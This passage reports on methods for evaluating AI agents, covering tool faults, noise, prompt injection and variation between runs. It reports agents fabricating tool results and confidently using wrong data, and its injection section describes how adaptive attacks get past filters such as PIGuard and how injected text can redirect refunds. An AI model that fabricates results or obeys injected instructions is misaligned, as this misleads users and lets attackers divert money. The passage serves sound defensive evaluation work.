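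How long a fault lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools to inject permanent, transient or intermittent faults. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) When most of the faults were permanent, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its fault-free score as one with 20 billion.

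A 60% fall is unsurprising when a tool the task needs never recovers. The reference answer should then change. If the shop's refund tool is down all day, the best an agent can do is tell Mei Davis so and pass her request to a person. A scorer that still requires a completed return gives this agent a zero, the same score as an agent that invents a confirmation.

### Loud and quiet faults

A tool fault is loud if the tool returns an error message the agent can see, and quiet if it returns something that looks normal, such as a list with its second half missing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares three loud faults with a quiet one that corrupts the tool's output. Each run contains a single fault at or after the midpoint of the task, and later calls work normally, so every agent has a chance to recover.

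That design measures recovery well, but the fault never occurs in some runs, and researchers must decide how to handle them. Two of the faults affect one particular tool, and the agent never called it at the right time in 29% of runs for one fault and 26% for the other. The researchers excluded every run in which a planned fault didn't occur, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. An agent that has already gone wrong may never reach the tool, so agents that were doing well may be overrepresented in the remaining runs. Comparing those runs with all the fault-free runs could make the fault look less harmful than it is. A fairer comparison would use only fault-free runs in which the agent called the same tool.

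*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invented results even after receiving an error message, and that a truncated result gives them no error to reason about. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded an agent's tool responses, then reran the agent with a response altered by one of 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. The failures were usually silent, with the agent confidently using wrong data.

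Suppose Mei Davis bought a steel bottle and a plastic one, but the shop's system lists only the steel one in her order. When she asks to return "the bottle", an agent that would otherwise have asked which one she means starts a return for the steel bottle. The test is fair if the agent could have noticed the fault, for example because the order total is too high for a single bottle. If the total is missing too, no agent could notice, so the failure isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent.

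An explicit error can also mislead an agent. The return may go through but the reply may get lost, so the agent gets a timeout for an action that succeeded. Retrying immediately could issue a second refund, so the agent should first look up the order's status. The scorer should check the database for duplicates as well as the intended return.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

Even when every tool works, the environment can change while an agent is doing a task. Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, introduced in *ARE* (2025) and described separately in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote its 800 basic scenarios. In one, the user tells the agent to ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model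 generates its output. An action due at a set time counts only if it happens no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

A program compares each of the agent's actions that changes something with the annotators' list of required actions. The agent may read anything. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the program agreed with their labels 98% of the time.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the timed scenarios. When the researchers counted each action as taking one second, however long the model thought, its timed score rose to 34.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A test that stops the clock while the model thinks would have hidden this problem. The published scores are still somewhat high because they exclude delays from server faults. Scores were lower in real-time trials, largely because providers limited the number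 of requests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and faster models may do much better.

Gaia2 also has a noise setting. By default, tools fail 10% of the time, and ten irrelevant events, such as new emails or products, arrive every minute. The researchers can also change the tools' names and descriptions. None of this changes the correct answer, so they could add noise to 160 existing scenarios without writing new ones.

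| Noise level | Claude 4 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| Low | 35.0% |
| Medium (default) | 23.8% |
| High | 8.1% |

All four scores correspond to whole numbers of the 160 scenarios (50, 56, 38 and 13), which suggests a single run at each level. The apparent benefit of a little noise is therefore probably chance, and the fall at the default level could be too, but the fall at the high level is too large to be chance. The agent lost about a quarter of its score at the default level and three quarters at the high level, so calling it "robust to noise" means little without specifying the level. Tool failures and irrelevant events also increased together, so the scores can't show which caused the decline.

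The measured effect of noise also depends on the baseline. On the 160 scenarios selected for the noisy runs, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise and 27.7% with it, a loss of 3.5 points. The main results also give its average over the five basic groups of scenarios, 37.6%, but using that as the baseline would overstate the loss at about ten points because the average isn't limited to those 160 scenarios.

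### Noise selected to do harm

The faults so far came from random draws or a fixed script. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two universities, instead searched for noise that hurts agents' performance. They first studied logs of conversations between users and agents. They kept the kinds of noise that were common and caused a lot of extra interaction, and sorted them into five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise.

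Their examples start from a clean case in which a passenger asks how many suitcases her reservation allows, and the airline's tool returns an economy ticket with one bag.

| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instructions | The words "exactly" and "with my reservation" are gone |
| User | Inconsistent instructions | She thinks it is either one suitcase or three |
| User | Redundant information | She asks the same question again in other words |
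| User | Topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | She asks whether she could bring one more or avoid the fee |
| Tool | Execution failure | The service is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The cabin class and the number of paid bags are missing |
| Tool | Erroneous output | The record shows first class and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A note claims that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free |
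| Tool | Redundant information | The record includes log numbers and several timestamps |

A language model *G* produces the noise by rewriting a user message or a tool result *x*, following a prompt θ. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to make a reference agent *A* perform as badly as possible:

θ* = arg max<sub>θ</sub> *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), provided that the task remains solvable.

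Here *L* is the loss in the reference agent's performance. They used OpenAI's o3 as the reference, then applied the prompt unchanged to every model in the test. They expected noise that disrupts a strong agent to disrupt others as well.

Tasks must remain solvable, because otherwise the search would soon converge on deleting the answer, the most effective disturbance. Wang and colleagues state this condition but don't explain how they checked it, and their examples show how hard checking can be. The incomplete record still contains the bag allowance, so the agent can answer. The erroneous record says three bags instead of one, so the agent can recover only if something prompts it to look again and the second lookup returns the true record. A test developer can check that a task is solvable by having a person or a scripted agent reach the reference answer in the disturbed environment, using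 only what the tested agent can see.

The benchmark also defines a score that requires a sound path. Let *I*<sub>task</sub> be 1 if the outcome is correct, and let *I*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if step *i* is consistent with the task and shows no deviation caused by the noise. For a run with *T* steps,

score = *I*<sub>task</sub> × *I*<sub>1</sub> × *I*<sub>2</sub> × … × *I*<sub>*T*</sub>.

This denies credit to an agent that believes a false record and then reaches the right answer through a second mistake. But one bad step sets the whole score to zero, even if the agent notices and corrects the error, as a shop would want. The score is also sensitive to judging errors. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, a perfect run of 30 steps fails about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>). The paper describes its main measure as the average success rate over four trials, and it is unclear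 whether the figures below apply the stricter rule.

### Results on AgentNoiseBench

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on a quarter of the tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, another test with simulated users, and on 500 questions from two sets that require searching for facts. These are some of the results on τ²-Bench, all with reasoning switched on except for GPT-4.1:

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Share kept with tool noise |
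|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 75% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 78% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |

Across all models and tests, noise reduced scores by an average of 20.8%. On τ²-Bench, tool noise did more damage than user noise. The researchers argue that a model can often work out what an unclear customer means but can't deduce what a database contains. This is reasonable, although the difference was much smaller on VitaBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 with either kind of noise.

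The noise was supposed to hurt o3 most, yet o3 kept a larger share of its τ²-Bench score than any other model, with both user noise and tool noise. o3 may be unusually robust, or the search may have stopped well short of the worst noise available. Either way, the results are not a worst case for any of the models, since a search directed at GPT-5.2 might have found noise that hurts it more.

The researchers also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because reasoning models tend to treat noise as meaningful and base their reasoning on it. Their main results only partly support this. They tested eight models in versions with and without reasoning. On τ²-Bench with tool noise, six of the eight kept a larger share of their score with reasoning on. For the two exceptions, both Gemini models, the share differed by about two percentage points or less between the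 two versions.

The breakdown by kind of noise contains errors that make it hard to use. Every model has the same score on airline tasks with boundary probing as without noise, and the same score on in-store tasks with redundant tool output as without it. The score for o3 on clean delivery tasks is 39.0% in the user noise results and 53.7% in the tool noise results, a larger gap than most of the effects under study. The paper names contradictory instructions as the most harmful user noise and says ambiguity had a limited effect, but in its retail results ambiguity hurt every model more than contradiction did. A shop deciding which faults to fix first would do better to measure them on its own tools.

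### From a stress result to an expected rate

GPT-5.2's score of 0.61 with tool noise doesn't mean that 39% of customers would have a bad experience. It describes runs with noise that the researchers had selected for being harmful. To predict a deployment rate, the shop can use the earlier reweighting formula with two conditions, where *f* is the share of real conversations that a tool fault disturbs:

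*R* = (1 − *f*) × *s*<sub>clean</sub> + *f* × *s*<sub>noisy</sub>.

Suppose the shop's logs show that a fault disturbed 4% of its conversations. Treating the τ²-Bench scores as if they came from the shop's own tasks, GPT-5.2 would succeed in 0.96 × 81% + 0.04 × 61% = 80.2% of conversations. The fault rate changes the comparison between models as well:

| Conversations with a fault | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
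|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| 4% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| 55% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 61.0% | 56.0% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in the stress test, but Qwen3-Max would serve more customers unless faults affected more than about 55% of conversations. A shop that chose by stress score alone would probably choose the wrong model.

The 61% figure is doubtful here, because ordinary timeouts are likely to be less harmful than noise tuned to disrupt. This hardly matters at a 4% fault rate, because the overall success rate would be 81% if faults did no harm and 0.96 × 81% = 77.8% if every disturbed conversation failed. Measuring the fault rate therefore narrows the answer to a range of about three points before anyone has tested how the agent handles faults. If faults mostly occur at busy times, or in long conversations that are difficult anyway, the shop should group its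 conversations by time of day or length before reweighting.

A stress test can still reveal harm that barely changes the success rate. Out of 10,000 returns a month, 400 would meet a fault. If the agent issues a second refund after a lost reply in one of every 20 of these, the shop pays 20 extra refunds. At $54.04 each, they cost about $1,081 a month, while the success rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The selected noise, whatever its frequency, is useful if it exposes this behaviour before launch.

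### Hidden instructions and fixed attacks

An agent that handles returns reads text from strangers, including emails, product reviews and web pages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them. *AutoPI* (2026) defines correct behaviour as obeying the developer's instructions and the user's request, and treating everything the agent retrieves as data, even when it is phrased as a command.

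AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) made this testable with realistic tasks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this kind separate the user's legitimate task from the attacker's objective. A later version has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker tasks, according to *PIPETTE* (2026). Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker task, and the evaluator can report how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures are necessary because an agent that refuses to read any email is safe from attacks in email but can't complete tasks that require reading it.

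AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed text, so they suit a deterministic test set. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that such tests give a false sense of security. In most current benchmarks, the right course of action doesn't depend on what the tools return, so a prepared text can succeed without being adapted to the situation. The survey also criticises scoring by final state alone. An agent that starts to carry out an attacker's plan but fails because it mistypes an account number would count as having resisted. Checking the steps as well as the result, as in a structural audit, would catch this.

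A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time. Once the attacks are public, developers can train a model or a filter on them, deliberately or because the text ends up in training data. The agent then resists those particular sentences but may not resist the same idea in other words, and attackers have no reason to keep using text that no longer works. A failure is still informative, since an agent that obeys a two-year-old attack has a serious problem, but a pass gives the shop much less information.

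### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive evaluation, a program or a person sees how the defended agent reacted to an attack, revises the attack and tries again. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which automated methods outperformed hand-written injections, and introduces a cheaper method in which a language model improves an attack in a few attempts. It tests ten defences on five models and six groups of tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against many of the defences. PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

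*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the small model Qwen3-4B. PIGuard and two other defences did well against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones in up to 50.0% of cases. The gap between the fixed and adaptive results doesn't directly measure the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered a subset of 40 that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable.

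*PIPETTE*, which uses sets of the same sizes, explains that it selected 40 cases in which a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. Adaptive attacks take many attempts, so limiting them to cases where the model is known to be vulnerable saves money. But a success rate of 50% then means 20 of 40 vulnerable cases. If the attacks had failed on all of the other 380 cases, the rate over all 420 would be 4.8%, and if they had succeeded on all of them, it would be 95%. To measure how much adapting adds, an evaluator would run the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases, with the same defence in place, and compare the results.

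A large collection of attacks doesn't guarantee coverage either. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares existing benchmarks by the user's task, the attacker's instruction and the route by which that instruction reaches the agent. It warns that a defence's result on one benchmark may not extend to the others. One of these benchmarks contains 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, taken from a public competition whose participants could adapt to the defences they met. These attacks don't test a shop's agent against instructions that arrive through product reviews or order notes.

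The results of adaptive tests depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, how skilful it is and what it can observe. In these experiments the attacker can see every result of the defended agent, which gives it an advantage over someone who sends a single email and never learns what happened. This access is fairly realistic for a public shop, since anyone can place an order, contact the agent and watch its response. A failed adaptive attack shows only that this attacker found no way through in the attempts it had.

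*AgentNoiseBench* tuned its noise to o3 once, so it tests every later model with the same fixed set. Developers can train against that set, just as they can against a published list of attacks.

### Why attacks have no natural rate

The formula for tool faults wouldn't give the shop a useful forecast of attacks, even if the shop put in the share of last year's messages that contained hidden instructions. A server doesn't time out more often because the agent handles timeouts badly, whereas an attacker who finds that an agent handles a certain message badly will send it again, and others may copy it. The frequency of attacks therefore depends on how often they succeed and how much attackers gain, and both change when the shop installs a new agent or defence.

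Averages over tasks mislead for the same reason. Suppose an attack fails on 39 of 40 tasks and always works on the remaining one, which issues refunds. The average success rate is 2.5%, but the attacker will use only the task that works. A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). An ordinary fault with the same 1% rate would inconvenience a customer about once in a hundred visits.

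An evaluator can instead describe a specific attacker, including what it knew about the defence, how many attempts it had and which tasks it could choose from, then report how often at least one attempt achieved the attacker's goal. The shop can compare two defences against that attacker without claiming to know how many attacks will come.

It can also limit what a successful attack achieves. For example, if an agent obeyed an instruction to send Mei Davis's refund to a stranger's card, τ-bench's built-in check against the customer's profile would block the refund. The check works no matter how often anyone attacks or how persuasive the text is, as long as the attacker can't change the profile first. A deterministic test is a good way to check that the tool enforces such a rule, because it can call the tool directly with a forbidden card and confirm that no money moves.

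## Measuring variation between runs and between deployments

A tool that enforces a rule gives the same answer every time a test calls it with a forbidden card, but an agent may complete Mei Davis's return in one run and mishandle it in the next, even though the case hasn't changed. If the agent completes 70% of a shop's test returns, that figure also depends on which returns the shop included, and another shop with different customers and rules could see a quite different rate. Repeating each case reduces the uncertainty from the agent's randomness, and adding cases reduces the uncertainty from the choice of cases, but neither shows how much results differ between deployments.

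### Why the same input can produce different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical runs.

Repeated runs on the same input often produce different outputs even when the model always picks the most probable token, because the probabilities shift slightly between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so a long sum can come out differently when the order of the additions changes, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model writes, and every later token then depends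 on that choice.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a model on the same task in Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens matched, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and completed the task.

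In one study, researchers ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, ten times at each model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero. The best and worst runs of the same configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Temperature zero never reduced the variation between runs, but in one harness it lowered the success rate of DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A developer who chooses temperature zero to make a test repeatable may therefore get results that still vary, from a weaker agent than the one customers will use. Developers testing reasoning models may not have this choice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that providers don't let users set the temperature for these models.

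The agent's environment also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors and slow responses among the causes. A simulated customer also changes its wording from run to run.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handles the same request reliably. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure this. It is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If the agent succeeds on task *i* with probability ρ<sub>*i*</sub> and the runs are independent, then

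pass^k = average of ρ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*k*</sup>, and pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − ρ<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

pass@k suits work in which someone can cheaply check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. It would be a poor guide for refunds, since a shop can't issue eight and keep the correct one.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If every task has that success rate, pass^8 is 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 43%. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is (1 + 0.8<sup>8</sup>) / 2 = 58%. In both cases, pass@8 is nearly 100%. An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task and average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power *k* underestimates it when success rates differ between tasks.

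These figures describe eight runs of the same request. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random, the chance that the agent serves all of them is 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 43% in both cases, because each customer's request has a 90% chance of success. A shop can use the average rate to estimate how often a day passes without a failure, but it needs pass^k to tell whether the agent treats identical requests alike.

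With *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 groups of eight has no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. With nine successes it would be 20%, and with seven it would be zero. If the true success rate is 80%, the correct value is 17%, which no result from ten runs can give. The estimate is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over many tasks, but a reliable estimate for a single task needs far more than ten runs.

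In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average in the harness used to train it. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. The paper reports 24.9 points as the largest gap between these optimistic and pessimistic measures, but that figure is the largest gain from one attempt to five. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, pass^5 would be only 0.5%. Much of the agent's success must therefore come from tasks it solves nearly every time.

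Other studies also find that agents perform consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, shows that a stable average can hide this inconsistency. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 had a mean overall score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of 32 combinations of scenario and user, it passed the final check every time on 15, never on one, and only some of the time on 16.

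Newer models can be consistent across runs on one kind of decision and inconsistent on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks and groups them by whether the agent should continue, change course or stop. For GPT-6 Astra, pass^3 equals pass@3 on the stopping tasks, so it got each one right in all three attempts or in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on stopping tasks than on continuing tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed the reverse. On tasks that required changing course, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the highest score was 0.111.

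Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. They used 165 assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. All the models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures.

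A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate. With five runs, the score also overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but chance agreement among the runs raises its score to 0.2 on average.

### How many tasks, and how many runs of each

Let σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> be the variance of the success rates ρ<sub>*i*</sub> between tasks, and let σ<sub>W</sub><sup>2</sup> be the average of ρ<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − ρ<sub>*i*</sub>), the variance of single runs within a task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a mean score over *n* tasks with *k* runs each:

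Var = σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> / *n* + σ<sub>W</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*nk*).

Runs of one task share the same ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, so repeating them averages out the agent's randomness but not the luck of having picked an easy or a hard task. Suppose the variances are 0.12 between tasks and 0.09 within them. They add up to 0.21 = 0.7 × 0.3, as they must for an agent with an average success rate of 70%. The shop can divide 200 runs in several ways:

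| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.032 |

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so it is more than 10 points with 50 tasks and about 6 points with 200. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error with 50 tasks would be √(0.12 / 50) = 0.049.

An evaluator who treats 200 runs across 50 tasks as 200 independent results will report a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.053. Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate this mistake on simulated data with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the runs as independent gave 0.025. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating one success rate per task, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks.

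The formula also assumes that tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Microsoft's 400 cases, for example, come from only 20 scenarios. If variants of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evaluator should average within each scenario and use 20 as *n*. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, here 0.12 / 0.21 = 0.57. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* uses it to measure consistency. It depends on the test set as well as the agent, so adding very easy and very hard tasks would raise it without making the agent more consistent on the original ones.

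Repeated runs are still needed to calculate pass^k, separate the two variances and find the erratic tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. These results would lead a developer to look for a systematic fault in the Doubao agent and a source of instability in the Qwen agent, but a single run could have shown 0.10 for both.

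Repeats also make sense when new tasks are expensive. If writing and checking a task costs as much as *a* runs, about √(*a* × σ<sub>W</sub><sup>2</sup> / σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>) runs per task gives the most precise result for a given budget. With *a* = 20 and the variances above, that is √15, or about four runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is the extreme case, with 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task. Its results describe variation on that task in detail but can't show whether other tasks vary as much.

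Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks is another reason to repeat runs. An easy task raises both versions' scores, so most of the variation between tasks cancels out of the difference, and the agent's randomness becomes the main source of error. If σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs, detecting a true difference δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 16σ<sup>2</sup> / δ<sup>2</sup> runs of each version. Bjarnason and colleagues' median σ was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of each version, and a one-point gain about 36. With 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a two-point gain would take about 90 runs of each version.

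Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model before and after further training that rewarded successful runs. On 104 banking tasks, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The standard errors are 3.0 and 3.4 points for the two rates, but only 1.2 points for the gain. The published figures fit a calculation that counts only randomness between runs, assuming 20 runs per task. If they were calculated that way, the gain is precise for these 104 tasks but should have a wider margin of error for other banking tasks, because the effect of training varied between tasks (69 improved and 28 got worse). Across all the business scenarios, the two versions had almost the same pass@20. Training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, which customers would notice even though it doesn't show up in pass@20.

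### How deployments differ

The original Qwen model's success rate across the five simulated businesses ranged from 45.7% in consulting to 64.0% in retail. The standard deviation between businesses is about 7 points, roughly twice what the choice of tasks alone would produce. A sixth business that used the average of 52% to predict its own success rate could easily be wrong by 7 points or more, however precisely the researchers had measured the other five. An evaluator who has tested only one deployment cannot estimate this spread.

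Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the broadest picture of those deployments. From April to November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot. The systems spanned 26 domains, most often technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and some belonged to more than one. The main users were employees of the same organisation for 52% of systems, external customers for 40% and other software for 8%. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows whose sequence of tasks was fixed in advance.

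τ-bench resembles only some of these systems. It has an external customer, no supervising employee and an agent that chooses its own steps. In many of the surveyed systems, an employee would see a wrong refund before it went out, so a test of the agent alone would overstate the harm. Such a test also leaves out whether the employee would notice the mistake.

Pan and colleagues think their own professional networks are probably overrepresented among the survey's respondents, and the teams they interviewed were mainly in the Americas. All survey questions were optional, and the often-quoted result that 74% of systems rely on human evaluation comes from only 31 answers. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

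AI companies have much larger samples, but only of their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn took about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes.

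The same study shows how often two of the omissions discussed earlier occur in coding work. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 13% of the time it was because the request was vague or incomplete. When users interrupted it, 5% of the time it was to change the requirements. Since users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, they interrupt to change the requirements in about 0.3% to 0.5% of turns. The rate of goal shifts must be higher than this, because users can also wait for the agent to finish before asking for something else.

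The percentages depend on what the researchers count. Anthropic warns that sampling individual tool calls overrepresents long workflows. If 10% of a shop's conversations take 30 calls each and the rest take three, the long conversations make up 53% of the calls. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of another platform in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens. Tokens are a third unit, so that figure isn't comparable with percentages of calls or systems. A shop that wants to predict successful conversations has to count conversations when it sets the weights *p*(*c*) in the deployment formula.

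OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex, its agent for coding and office work, a task that would take a person over an hour. This is a share of users, so it doesn't show how many tasks were that long. The underlying study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), compares OpenAI's staff with outside organisations and individuals. Measured in tokens, Codex rather than ChatGPT produced 99.8% of the text generated for OpenAI's staff, 63% for organisations and 16.5% for individuals, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A test set drawn from a developer's own employees could therefore contain only real data and still represent customers badly.

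Success also varies with the people who use an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions by apparent novices ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. The researchers compared sessions with similar work and similar estimated value, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a clearly written session may score well on both. If the rates are about right, a company where 60% of sessions are by novices would see 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21% verified success, and one with 10% novices would see 28.5%. The same agent would look a third better at the second company. (The mix of work also changes over time, which affects how long a test set stays useful.)

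### Cases too rare for a random sample

If a condition occurs in a share *r* of requests, a random sample of *n* requests misses it with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of including at least one example, *n* must be about 3 / *r*.

| Share of requests | Sample for a 95% chance of one example | Sample for 100 examples on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 12,500 |
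| 0.2% | 1,497 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |

One example proves that a condition exists but gives only a very rough idea of how often it occurs. With *x* examples of it, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2 / √*x* of the estimate, or 40% with 25 examples and 20% with 100. Real collections are often too small to supply that many examples, and Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynAE* that they may contain few outliers.

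Even if an agent passes all *n* independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, so 300 clean runs are consistent with one failure in 100. A claim of fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean runs. Running 30 cases 100 times each would not meet this requirement, because those runs would miss any fault that only other cases trigger.

The shop can save most of this effort by creating the rare condition on purpose. In the earlier example, a tool fault disturbed 4% of returns, and the agent issued a second refund in one of every 20 of those, or 0.2% of all returns. A random sample of 500 returns would include no second refunds 37% of the time. If the tester injects the fault into every run, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. About 460 runs on different returns would measure the 5% rate to within two percentage points. A random sample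 would need about 11,400 returns to include that many faults. The shop can then find the frequency of faults in its logs, which are easy to search, and multiply it by the measured rate to estimate how often second refunds occur overall. The estimate is sound only if the injected faults resemble the real ones.

Rare failures can also be too serious to average with other results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. They treat safety as a separate requirement.

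Testers can deliberately create only the requests they think of, and many rare requests are ones nobody has thought of. Rare requests can be common as a group. If 200 kinds of unusual request each make up 0.1% of traffic, together they make up 20%. A random sample of 500 conversations would miss about 121 of these kinds, which account for 12% of traffic.

A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much a sample misses by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size. Here about 61 kinds would appear once, and 61 / 500 is again about 12%. The shop has not measured the success rate for that 12%, which could add anywhere from 0 to 12 percentage points to the overall rate.

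## Measuring how far synthetic traces are from real ones

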